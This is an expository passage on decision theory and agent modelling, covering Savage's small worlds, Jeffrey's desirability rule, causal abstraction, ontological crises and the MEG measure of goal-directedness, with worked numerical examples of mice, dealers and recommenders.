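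This is a difficulty for Savage's theorem, which requires an outcome to have the same utility in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones. Suppose a glass has a utility of 6 in hot weather and 2 in cold, no lemonade has a utility of 0, and someone considers the two kinds of weather equally likely. A ticket for lemonade if it is hot then has an expected utility of 3, and a ticket for lemonade if it is cold has an expected utility of 1. An observer who assumes that lemonade has the same utility in both kinds of weather will conclude that the person puts the chance of heat at 75% and values a glass at 4. These figures give the correct expected utilities for both tickets and for a guaranteed glass, but the person actually puts the chance of heat at 50%.

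A different prize would expose the mistake. If cocoa is worth 2 in the heat and 6 in the cold, the same reasoning applied to tickets for cocoa gives a 25% chance of heat. Savage used the term "pseudo-microcosm" for a small world that obeys his axioms but yields the wrong probabilities, and he admitted that he had no practical test for spotting one. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) cites his later remark, in an exchange with the economist Robert Aumann, that his discussion of small worlds reflected an awareness of the trouble with utilities that don't depend on the state.

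The natural fix is to include the weather in the outcome, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that assigns "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to a cold day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension because adding detail to the outcomes makes it more plausible that their utilities are independent of the state, but also increases the number of nonsensical acts the agent has to rank.

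Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, a point Binmore (2017) makes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* to readers who treat the theory as the right method for every choice. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the two proverbs Savage used to illustrate this limit. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

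### Jeffrey's averaging rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the strict division between states and outcomes. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) he assigned a desirability to any proposition at all, including "Jones buys the convertible" and "it is hot". The desirability of a proposition $X$ is the average of the desirabilities of its finer cases, weighted by their probabilities given $X$:

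$$\mathrm{des}(X)=\sum_i P(Y_i\mid X)\,\mathrm{des}(X\text{ and }Y_i)$$

The cases $Y_i$ must not overlap, and together they must cover every way $X$ can be true. For example, \$100 might have a utility of 10 to a second-hand dealer if she earned it honestly and −30 if it came from stolen goods. If 5% of her profitable deals involve stolen goods, the desirability of making \$100 is $0.95\times10+0.05\times(-30)=8$. Dividing the honest deals further into furniture and paintings does not change this total, because the desirability of an honest deal is already the average over the two.

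The weights have to be probabilities for this to work. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes an investor who compares stocks under three economic scenarios and, knowing nothing about which will occur, weights them equally. The first stock pays 49, 70 and 2 in the three scenarios, an average of 40.3. The second pays 22, 76 and 25, an average of 41, so the investor buys it. If the investor then splits the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars and weights the four cases equally, the averages become 42.5 and 36.25, and the investor buys the first stock instead. Under Jeffrey's rule, the two new cases would share the first scenario's original probability, and the choice would stay the same.

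Jeffrey's rule assumes that the finer desirabilities exist. Shafer (1986) gives a reason to doubt this in *Savage Revisited*. He argues that people construct small worlds as frameworks for judging probability and utility, and that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument that compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance, which may or may not be convincing. If Shafer is right, Jones may have no settled utility for owning a convertible while a relative is ill until he thinks about it, and then the coarse utility isn't an average of finer ones. According to Denœux, Shafer's own decision theory replaces utilities with goals.

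The philosopher James Joyce accepts that people reason in small worlds. But in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) he argues that someone who relies on such a coarse analysis is committed to thinking that a complete, grand-world analysis would support the same choice. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), he also objects that David Lewis's version of decision theory doesn't apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. In Lewis's version, each state is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does. *Interventionist decision theory* tries to rescue Lewis's theory with causal models, which can cover a few variables at a time.

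### When a coarse utility is exact

Jeffrey's rule gives the dealer's \$100 a desirability of 8, but that figure depends on where she buys. To see when one number is enough, let $o$ stand for a fine outcome and $c$ for the cell that contains it, a cell being a set of values that the coarse description lumps together. The expected utility of an act $d$ is then

$$EU(d)=\sum_c P(c\mid d)\,\Big[\sum_{o\in c}P(o\mid c,d)\,U(o)\Big]$$

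The bracket is the average utility of the cell when the agent chooses $d$. A utility function over cells gives every act its correct score if this average is the same for every act. That is certain to happen in a given cell if either of two conditions holds:

- The utility is constant within the cell, so the odds inside it don't matter.
- The odds within the cell don't depend on the act, so the average comes out the same even if the utilities differ.

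(The averages can also agree by luck, for instance if one market has more stolen goods but the dealer enjoys its honest deals enough to offset them.) The formula has the same form as the induced utility over clicks, with cells in place of clicks.

To someone who doesn't care where money comes from, \$100 has the same utility whether earned or stolen, so "wants money" describes them exactly, whatever opportunities they have. Suppose someone else values \$100 at 10 if earned and −30 if stolen, and can choose between two jobs that pay \$100 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. The jobs score 9 and 6, and "wants money" still gives both scores exactly because all the money is earned. If this person could also steal \$100 by picking pockets, with a 95% success rate, someone who only wanted money would score that option at 9.5 and take it, but this person's actual score for it is −28.5.

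The dealer's case is less obvious, because some of her money comes from stolen goods all along:

| Where the dealer buys | Chance of a \$100 profit | Share of profits from stolen goods | True expected utility | Score with 8 per profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First market | 0.9 | 5% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Second market | 0.6 | 5% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| First market, after checking where the goods came from | 0.8 | 0% | 8.0 | 6.4 |

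As long as she can only choose between the markets, a utility of 8 per profit describes her choices exactly, even though she cares a great deal about theft. Once she can check the goods, the odds depend on what she does. She accepts a lower chance of profit in order to check, which someone who only wanted money would not do. Whether a coarse objective fits an agent therefore depends partly on the options it has, and a new option can make a perfect description false without any change in the agent.

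The odds must also not depend on anything the agent observes and acts on. If the dealer can recognise a nervous seller and walk away, the share of stolen goods among her profits depends on her policy, even if she always goes to the same market. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains a related condition from Lewis, who called a set of states rich if adding any hypothesis about how outcomes depend on acts leaves the value of an act in a state unchanged. This is a version of constant utility within a cell, and it requires very full descriptions.

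### Causal abstraction

A coarse utility only has to score acts correctly, whereas a coarse causal model has to predict what would happen if someone changed one of its variables. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) defines what it takes for a simpler model to agree with a detailed one about the effects of such interventions. The definition, called an exact transformation, uses one map from detailed states to coarse states and another from detailed interventions to coarse interventions. Intervening in the detailed model and then coarsening the result must give the same probabilities for the coarse outcomes as coarsening the intervention and carrying it out in the simpler model.

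Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, model an election at two levels of detail. There are 99 voters, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, while the coarse model has only the number of votes from each group and the winner. Running the first advertisement in the detailed model and then counting the votes by group gives the same probabilities as running it in the coarse model. An intervention that makes voter 3 vote yes has no counterpart in the coarse model, because one vote doesn't fix the group's total. The two models therefore match only for a list of allowed interventions, in this case the advertisements.

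Beckers and Halpern think Rubenstein and colleagues' definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. Under it, even two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if each allows no interventions and has only one possible course of events. In another of their examples, $X_1$ determines $X_2$ in one model, while the two variables are unconnected in the other. The models still count as abstractions of each other if the analyst may set only $X_1$ in the first model and must set both variables to the same value in the second.

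Their stricter definition removes the freedom that makes this possible. The map $\tau$ from detailed to coarse states determines which interventions correspond, every coarse state must have a detailed state behind it, and the match must hold in all background conditions $u$, not just on average:

$$\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big)=M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega_\tau(i)\big)$$

On the left, the detailed model $M_L$ computes the outcome under the intervention $i$, and $\tau$ coarsens that outcome. On the right, $\tau_U$ coarsens the background conditions and $\omega_\tau$ coarsens the intervention, and the simpler model $M_H$ computes the outcome from these.

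Even sensible coarse variables may satisfy this only for some interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its speed, height and mass, and more coarsely by its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass changes both energies, but setting the mass alone doesn't correspond to setting the energies to particular values, because they also depend on speed and height. The coarse model works if the analyst always sets speed, height and mass together.

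### Total cholesterol

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol raises the rate of heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol lowers it. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, imagine a nutritionist who adds the two together and studies the total. Suppose the risk of heart disease in per cent is $10+0.1\times\text{LDL}-0.2\times\text{HDL}$ (the figures are invented). A patient with an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 200 and a risk of 15%. Another patient, with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 80, has the same total but a risk of 6%. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no single effect on the risk of heart disease. A coarse model that uses only the total predicts the same risk for both combinations, so it can't be right about both.

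The total violates what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, under which two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects.

What follows for a goal stated over the total? A program that wants a low total for its own sake has a definite objective, because every total gets a number and the split doesn't matter to it. But if the program wants a low total as a means to a healthy heart, the total has no definite worth. Consider three ways of bringing the first patient down to 180:

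| Treatment | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 50 | 200 | 15% |
| Drug that lowers LDL | 130 | 50 | 180 | 13% |
| Drug that lowers HDL | 150 | 30 | 180 | 19% |
| Diet that lowers both, LDL four times as much | 134 | 46 | 180 | 14.2% |

A program that minimises the total ranks the three treatments equally, although one of them makes the patient worse off than no treatment at all. If the diet were the only treatment, and doctors could vary only how strictly the patient followed it, each total would correspond to a single split, and every point off the total would reduce the risk by 0.04 percentage points. A utility over the total would then be exact for that patient. A physician who had worked only with such diets might reasonably describe the aim as lowering cholesterol, and could discover the error in that description only once the drugs became available.

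### Abstractions that hold roughly

Hardly any coarse description outside a textbook passes these tests exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which describes real gases inaccurately but is still extremely useful. The paper's main example is El Niño, which climate scientists conventionally define by the average sea surface temperature over a rectangle of the Pacific. Earlier researchers had started from wind speeds and temperatures at many points on a map and looked for a coarse model of the region. They required an intervention on the coarse wind variable to have a well-defined effect, whichever detailed winds were used to carry it out. One state of their model corresponded to El Niño, but the model's predictions were only approximately right.

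Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, measure an abstraction's error as the largest distance between the probabilities from coarsening first and those from coarsening last, over all choices of causes and effects in the coarse model. An error of zero means that the abstraction is exact.

How much a small error in the probabilities matters depends on the stakes. Misjudging an outcome's probability by one percentage point changes an act's calculated expected utility by 1 if the outcome's utility differs from the alternative's by 100, and by 100 if it differs by 10,000.

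Errors in the utilities can be easier to bound. Suppose the news site's monthly subscriptions are worth 98 and its annual ones 102. Counting each one as 100 misstates the score of article A by at most 0.14 and that of article B by at most 0.09. A leads by 2.4, so it scores higher whichever plans readers pick. If monthly subscriptions are instead worth 20 and annual ones 120, the average in past records may still be 100, but B could score higher. If A attracted only monthly subscribers and B only annual ones, A would score 1.4 and B 5.3.

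Xia and Bareinboim instead keep the coarse variable and accept that it has lost information. In their main example, two companies offer three insurance plans. Two are cheap, with claim success rates of 90% and 10%, and the third is expensive, with a success rate of 90%. An analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" can't say what a cheap plan does. Xia and Bareinboim interpret "choose a cheap plan" from a given company as a lottery between the two cheap plans, weighted by how often that company normally offers each. The reputable company offers the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, so a claim under one of its cheap plans succeeds with probability $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. The other company's odds are reversed, so the probability is 0.26.

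In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. In the coarse model, the claim still depends on the company even when we know that the plan is cheap, so their graph needs an extra arrow from the company to the claim. They prove that the resulting model, which they call a projected abstraction, gives consistent answers to all questions about the coarse variables.

The method is less suitable for agents that care which cheap plan they get, because the odds in the lottery come from how the companies offered plans before anyone intervened. A customer who knows the success rates and can see both cheap plans will always pick the good one, which succeeds 90% of the time. Describing the customer as wanting a cheap plan makes the choice of company look unimportant, but it matters a great deal if the company picks the plan.

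### Choosing a grain to suit the utility

Causal abstraction groups values of a variable that have the same effects, while a coarse utility groups values that are equally good. Values can meet one requirement but not the other. A hundred dollars buys the same groceries whether earned or stolen, so a causal model of shopping can ignore the source of the money, but the shopper may still prefer to have earned it.

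Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, conclude that the right level of detail depends on the agent's utility function. They criticise a method that merges causes when they give every effect exactly the same probability, and merges effects when they are equally likely under every cause. In their example, a person can smoke Marlboros, smoke another brand or not smoke. Marlboro smokers have a 2.6% chance of dying before 50, smokers of other brands have a 2.4% chance, and their other probabilities are also close. The method keeps the brands separate because the probabilities aren't identical. It also merges dying before 50 with living to 90 or beyond, because the two outcomes happen to be equally likely for each of the three habits.

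That merger satisfies the second condition for an exact coarse utility, although it sounds absurd. An early death and a very long life are equally likely whatever the person smokes, so averaging their utilities for each habit leaves that habit's expected utility unchanged. The merger would cause errors if a treatment that prevented early deaths became available, because the odds would then depend on the act. Kinney and Watson's own rule for effects avoids this risk by merging two effects only if they have the same utility under every cause, which is the condition of constant utility within a cell.

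Their rule for causes goes further, merging all the options with the highest expected utility into one value and all the others into another. In their example, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, smoking Marlboro 1,772 and smoking other brands 1,729, so the rule merges the two kinds of smoking. This is enough for someone who will take the best option. But for someone who can't quit, the choice of brand changes expected utility by 43, so the rule would have to keep the brands separate. A description tailored to the best choice therefore loses the information needed to rank the other options, and it has to change whenever the best option becomes unavailable.

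This proposal is also hard to use for finding out an agent's objective, because choosing the grain requires already knowing the agent's utility. It seems safer to start with a fine description and lump outcomes together only after the agent has treated them alike in cases where it could have changed their relative odds. The dealer's choice between two markets isn't evidence that she is indifferent to theft, because she had no way to avoid it in either market.

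### When the agent's own model changes

So far the observer has chosen the description, but an agent may also state its goal in terms of its own model of the world and then replace that model with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) called it an "ontological crisis" when the original goal isn't well defined in the new model. The agent can't plan until it settles what the goal now means.

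The mildest case is a new model that only adds detail. For example, a medical program might start with a single variable for cholesterol and a utility that rises as that variable falls, then learn about LDL and HDL. Since each pair of values has a total, the old utility still assigns a number to every state of the new model, and the program can carry on minimising the total. It will be indifferent between a drug that lowers LDL and one that lowers HDL by the same amount. A program that lowered cholesterol only to prevent heart disease would keep that goal, recalculate how each kind of cholesterol affects it, and prefer the drug that lowers LDL. The two programs could have behaved identically until they learned that there were two kinds.

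The problem is worse if the old variable doesn't correspond to any grouping of states in the new model. Suppose a program models heat as a fluid, and its goal is to keep as much of that fluid as possible in a tank of water. Modern physics has no such fluid, but it does have temperature and energy, and heating liquid water raises both. If there is ice in the tank, heating can increase the energy without raising the temperature, because the added energy melts the ice. The old utility function doesn't specify which of the two to maximise.

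De Blanc looked for a general procedure and, for agents whose models have finitely many states, proposed searching for probabilistic maps between the old and new states under which each action has effects as similar as possible in the two models. Such a map is then used to carry the utility over to the new model. This resembles the test for causal abstraction but accepts an approximate match. The resulting utility is an average of old utilities, weighted by the map's probabilities. However, the old evidence may not determine which map to use. If the program has only ever heated liquid water, a map from the fluid to temperature and a map from the fluid to energy may fit its experience equally well.

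In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a similar question about goals that pass from one agent to another. He argues that what people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. A doctor, for example, wants a patient to be healthy, not just to have healthy-looking test results. If the doctor asks an AI system for help, something in the system's model has to represent health. The problem is to identify which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the ones a person cares about. There may be none. If someone wants an ancestor's spirit to be at peace, that preference is clear in their own model, but a model without spirits contains nothing it could refer to.

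Causal abstraction offers part of an answer. If health in the doctor's model is an abstraction of some set of variables in the system's model, then intervening on those variables will affect health as the doctor expects. In practice, the match will usually be approximate, and several candidate sets of variables will each be wrong in different cases. Choosing among them requires knowing which errors the doctor would mind, and the doctor may never have considered the cases where the candidates differ.

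## How well an attributed objective predicts behaviour

Most of the agents in the earlier examples were perfect maximisers, and two objectives were interchangeable if they gave every policy the same expected utility. Actual agents make mistakes. A recommender that shows A nine times in ten maximises neither clicks nor subscriptions, but either objective predicts its choices better than a coin toss would. Comparing objectives for such an agent requires knowing how well each one predicts its behaviour, and MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a measure of this.

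### How the score works

MEG builds on Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. A utility function by itself predicts only optimal choices, so a single mistake by the agent would refute the attribution. MEG therefore derives a family of predictions from the utility function, one for each level of success the agent might reach.

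Take an expected utility $u$ that at least one policy attains. Usually many policies attain it. The prediction for level $u$ is the most random of them, so that it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. The measure of randomness is entropy, $H_\pi(D\mid O)=-E_\pi[\log\pi(D\mid O)]$, where $O$ is what the agent observes before deciding and the logarithm is the natural one. Entropy is 0 if the observations settle the choice, and highest if all actions are equally likely. The prediction is then

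$$\pi_u=\arg\max_{\pi:\;E_\pi[U]=u}H_\pi(D\mid O)$$

For a single decision, these policies have what physicists call the Boltzmann form:

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid o)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,E[U\mid d,o]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,E[U\mid d',o]\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ represents how reliably the agent picks better actions, and varying it produces the whole family of policies. At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always chooses the best action. When $\beta$ is negative, it favours worse actions.

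The score of an actual policy $\pi$ is the accuracy of the best prediction in the family, minus the accuracy of guessing at random among the $n$ available actions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_u\;E_\pi\Big[\log\pi_u(D\mid O)-\log\tfrac1n\Big]$$

If the agent makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80% of the time. Let cheese have a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. The mouse's expected utility is then $0.8-0.2=0.6$. Setting $\beta=\log 2$ gives a predicted probability of walking towards the cheese of $2/(2+\tfrac12)=0.8$, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2=-0.50$, compared with $\log\tfrac12=-0.69$ for a coin toss, an improvement of 0.19. For a mouse that always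 walked towards the cheese, the improvement would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

These numbers measure the evidence for the cheese hypothesis over coin-tossing. Ten trials with the 80% mouse would typically favour the cheese hypothesis by a factor of about 7, and ten with the perfect mouse by a factor of 1,024.

To find the best $\beta$ for a given agent, an analyst can start from any value and adjust it. The slope of the accuracy with respect to $\beta$ is $E_\pi[U]-E_{\pi_\beta}[U]$, the agent's expected utility minus that of the predicted policy. The analyst raises $\beta$ if this difference is positive and lowers it if it is negative. At the best $\beta$, the two expected utilities are equal.

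Because $\beta$ is free, doubling the utilities halves the best $\beta$ and leaves the MEG score unchanged, so the units of utility don't matter. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that MEG adapts, in effect fixes $\beta$ at 1. With a known utility function, that method makes the perfect mouse look more goal-directed when cheese has a utility of 2 and no cheese −2 than when the utilities are 1 and −1, because the average log probability improves from −0.13 to −0.018.

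The score allows $\beta$ to be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign in such cases, but they don't, for simplicity. We also can't tell from the score why a mouse misses the cheese one time in five. It may have a poor sense of direction, or it may not care much about the cheese.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG fail to separate goal-directedness from ability. They define it instead as the share of its potential that an agent realises:

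$$GD=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{best performance its abilities allow}-\text{random performance}}$$

In a hypothetical task where random play earns 10 points and full use of an agent's abilities would earn 18, an agent that earns 16 has a goal-directedness of 0.75. To estimate the abilities, the researchers tested language models separately on the parts of a larger task. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, were reasonably good at estimating a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. This method measures how hard an agent tries to achieve a goal set by the experimenter. MEG is better suited to comparing candidate goals, although a clumsy agent will score low on all of them.

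### Fit along the causal chain

An observer often suspects that an agent cares about some variable $T$ but doesn't know which values of $T$ the agent prefers. The score for the target variable, $\mathrm{MEG}_T$, is then the highest score of any utility function over $T$.

MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about pseudo-terminal goals then takes a simple form. If $S$ screens off $D$ from $T$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le\mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

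The proof rests on the induced utility, which gives every policy the same expected value over $S$ as the original utility gives it over $T$. The two functions therefore have the same most random policy at each level of success. Write $\Pi_T$ for all the predictions that utility functions over $T$ can generate, and $\Pi_S$ for those that utility functions over $S$ can generate. Then $\Pi_T\subseteq\Pi_S$, and the best prediction in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. (The published proof prints this last inclusion the wrong way round.)

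The inequality can be strict. Suppose a mouse chooses among three rooms, which contain cheese with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. It enters the first room 45% of the time, the second 10% and the third 45%. Here $S$ is the room and $T$ is whether the mouse gets cheese. It gets cheese with probability

$$0.45\times0.9+0.1\times0.5+0.45\times0.1=0.5$$

and a mouse that picked rooms at random would do exactly as well. The best prediction from any utility over cheese has to match the mouse's own success rate, so it is the random policy, and the score is 0. Now consider a utility over rooms, with 1 for the two outer rooms and 0 for the middle one. The most random policy that enters an outer room 90% of the time is the mouse's own. Its score is $0.9\log0.45+0.1\log0.1+\log3\approx0.15$. This mouse looks aimless to an observer who records only cheese, and mildly goal-directed to one who records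 rooms.

In other cases the scores are equal, so they don't help in choosing between objectives. The recommender that always shows A rather than B scores 0.69 for subscriptions, for clicks and for the article. A recommender that always shows C, the article whose click rate is halfway between those of A and B, scores 0 for subscriptions and 0 for clicks, but $\log3\approx1.10$ for the article, the maximum for three actions. The score can therefore be used to rule out a distant objective, but a distant objective can never score higher than a nearer one that screens it off.

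An observer might choose the most distant variable that still fits as well as the nearer ones. Under this rule, the observer of the always-A recommender would choose subscriptions over clicks, and renewals over subscriptions if subscribers renew at a steady rate. The observer would then move on to anything else that renewals reliably cause, even if no one designed the program with that in mind. MacDermott and colleagues suggest instead looking at how behaviour changes under interventions, since a true goal should keep predicting well in new conditions, but they leave this to future work.

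### An objective that fits everything

At the near end of the chain are the agent's own actions. No prediction can be more accurate than the agent's actual policy, so no objective can score above

$$\log n-H_\pi(D\mid O)$$

Some utility function over observations and actions always reaches this ceiling. This function assigns each action, in each situation, the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it (or an extremely low number if the agent never takes it). With $\beta=1$, the Boltzmann formula then returns the agent's policy. A deterministic policy has entropy 0, so its score is the maximum, $\log n$. The description "it wants to do what it does" therefore predicts the behaviour of every deterministic system perfectly.

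Leaving the observations out of the target can reduce the score to 0. For a mouse that always follows the cheese, a utility over movement alone scores 0, because the mouse goes left and right equally often. A utility over cheese scores 0.69. This is consistent with the theorem, even though movement comes before cheese, because the proof requires the link from $S$ to $T$ to be the same under every policy. A step to the left always brings this mouse cheese, but would bring a randomly moving mouse cheese only half the time.

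The gap between an objective's score and the ceiling can show how much predictable behaviour the objective misses. Suppose another mouse always goes to cheese on the left, but goes to cheese on the right only 60% of the time. It gets cheese 80% of the time overall, so "wants cheese" scores 0.19, as before, but the ceiling for this mouse is 0.36. The gap comes from its preference for the left, which an objective over cheese alone leaves out. The earlier mouse went to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides and had a ceiling of 0.19, so "wants cheese" accounts for everything predictable about its behaviour.

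The general point about actions is familiar from debates over whether rational AI systems must have goals. Grace (2021) recounts it in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, using the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version of this in a setting where the observer attributes to the agent both beliefs about the environment and the goal of making some event, "success", happen at least once. They show that every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some such combination of goal and beliefs, and that no policy involving chance is the single best for any. For any deterministic policy, the observer can attribute the belief that departing from it would permanently remove the agent's chance of success. They doubt that explaining a real agent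 this way will often be fruitful. They also admit that their framework cannot rank such an explanation below more natural ones, and suspect that a way to do so would involve limits on the agent's memory and reasoning.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by letting the observer leave actions out of the target variables. This works, but the choice of level then depends on which variables the observer picks rather than on the score. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

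Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already taken a related approach in *Agents and Devices*, comparing the hypothesis that a system pursues a goal with the hypothesis that it is a "device", which responds to its inputs according to a table. Newton's laws predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. A program that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description would list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights.

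They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four balloons. The device hypothesis allowed any rule based on the triangle's last move and the type of square in front of it, and the agent hypothesis allowed four goals, one for each balloon. Both hypotheses allowed for errors and started with a probability of one half. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were overwhelmingly in favour of a device. When it went straight to one balloon, they were about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method also classified wall-following as the behaviour of a device, although an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

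A random walk of 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device, although neither hypothesis predicted it well. MEG compares each objective with chance, so it would give such a walk a score near 0. For simple, regular behaviour, comparing an objective with devices is a harder test than comparing it with chance. For example, some utility function over positions and directions would give running in circles a high MEG score, because the behaviour is far from random, but a short table predicts it just as well.

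If the prior favours short descriptions, as Orseau and colleagues propose for the general case, then a utility function that spells out every move has no advantage over a table that does the same. The result then depends on the language in which the observer measures length. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion to the paper by McGregor and colleagues, questions whether an observer can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour in this way, even in principle.

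### Broad and narrow goals

A utility function over "cheese or no cheese" is also a utility function over the kinds of cheese, and it treats all kinds alike. The best score over the detailed variable is therefore never lower than the best score over the coarse one, whether or not screening off holds.

A particular narrow goal can still score lower than a broad one. Suppose a mouse can go to some cheddar, to some brie or to an empty corner, and compare two hypotheses, each with a utility of 1 for what the mouse wants and 0 for everything else:

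| How often the mouse chooses cheddar, brie, nothing | "Wants cheese" | "Wants cheddar" |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The first two rows are what one would hope for, but the third is more troublesome. A mouse that likes both cheeses equally but always takes the cheddar out of habit behaves the same as a mouse that likes only cheddar, and the narrow goal scores much higher. This is because "wants cheese" predicts an even split between the two kinds, since the most random way of always getting cheese is to choose either kind with equal probability.

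MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row in between. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards 30% of the time. The reward is 10 in the goal region, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They made the goal region between one and four squares long, computed an optimal policy for each version, and scored that policy against the true reward. They also scored it against the best reward function that a small neural network could find:

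| Length of the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

(The scores are far above 0.69 because they add up over many moves.)

With four goal squares, the fitted reward scores almost twice as high as the reward for which the policy is optimal. The policy consistently heads for the nearest part of the region, so it also does well on a narrower goal that rewards only those squares. Fewer policies do well on the narrower goal, so doing well on it is stronger evidence of deliberate pursuit. This result is sensible for judging whether the agent pursues anything, but choosing the reward with the higher score would misidentify what the designer rewarded.

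This small-scale work from 2024 ran on a laptop, and its figures for the fitted reward are rough. With a single goal square, the fitted reward scores lower than the true one. If the network is flexible enough to represent the true reward, a complete search would have reached at least 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search may settle on a poor solution, so it gives only a lower bound.

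A second experiment made the agent's policy increasingly random. When the agent departed from the best move 10% of the time, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for a fitted one. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The low score at 10% is surprising for an agent that usually chooses the best move. One possible reason is that a Boltzmann agent makes most of its mistakes where they lose little reward, whereas these policies were as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score depends on which mistakes an agent makes as well as how many.

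### Mice without cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard challenge the definition with variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. They conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

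MEG's formula gives the opposite result. If the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, all policies have the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, so the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest score available in such a grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness on an absolute scale, not relative to the best available score, so a score of 0 means there is no such evidence.

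But the example also shows a limitation of MEG. Suppose the mouse doesn't know the cheese is gone and methodically searches every corner for it. A human observer would say that it wants cheese, but MEG would still be 0, because the formula uses the actual chances of finding cheese, not the mouse's estimate of them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean the goal is absent.

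Mistaken beliefs also matter in less contrived cases. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through grids towards a goal square, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The reconstruction was only about 70% accurate, so some of this agreement may be due to chance. But a measure that scores moves against the real grid will count such moves as evidence against the goal. McGregor and colleagues' framework allows for false beliefs, but this admits many more explanations of the same behaviour.

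In another variation, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone. It can't move, so optimal and random behaviour are again indistinguishable. They treat this case as a step towards the next one because MEG may already handle it. MEG does handle it, since a stone with one possible action has a maximum score of $\log1=0$. If the model lists "left" and "right" as actions that leave the stone where it is, every policy has the same expected utility and the score is again 0.

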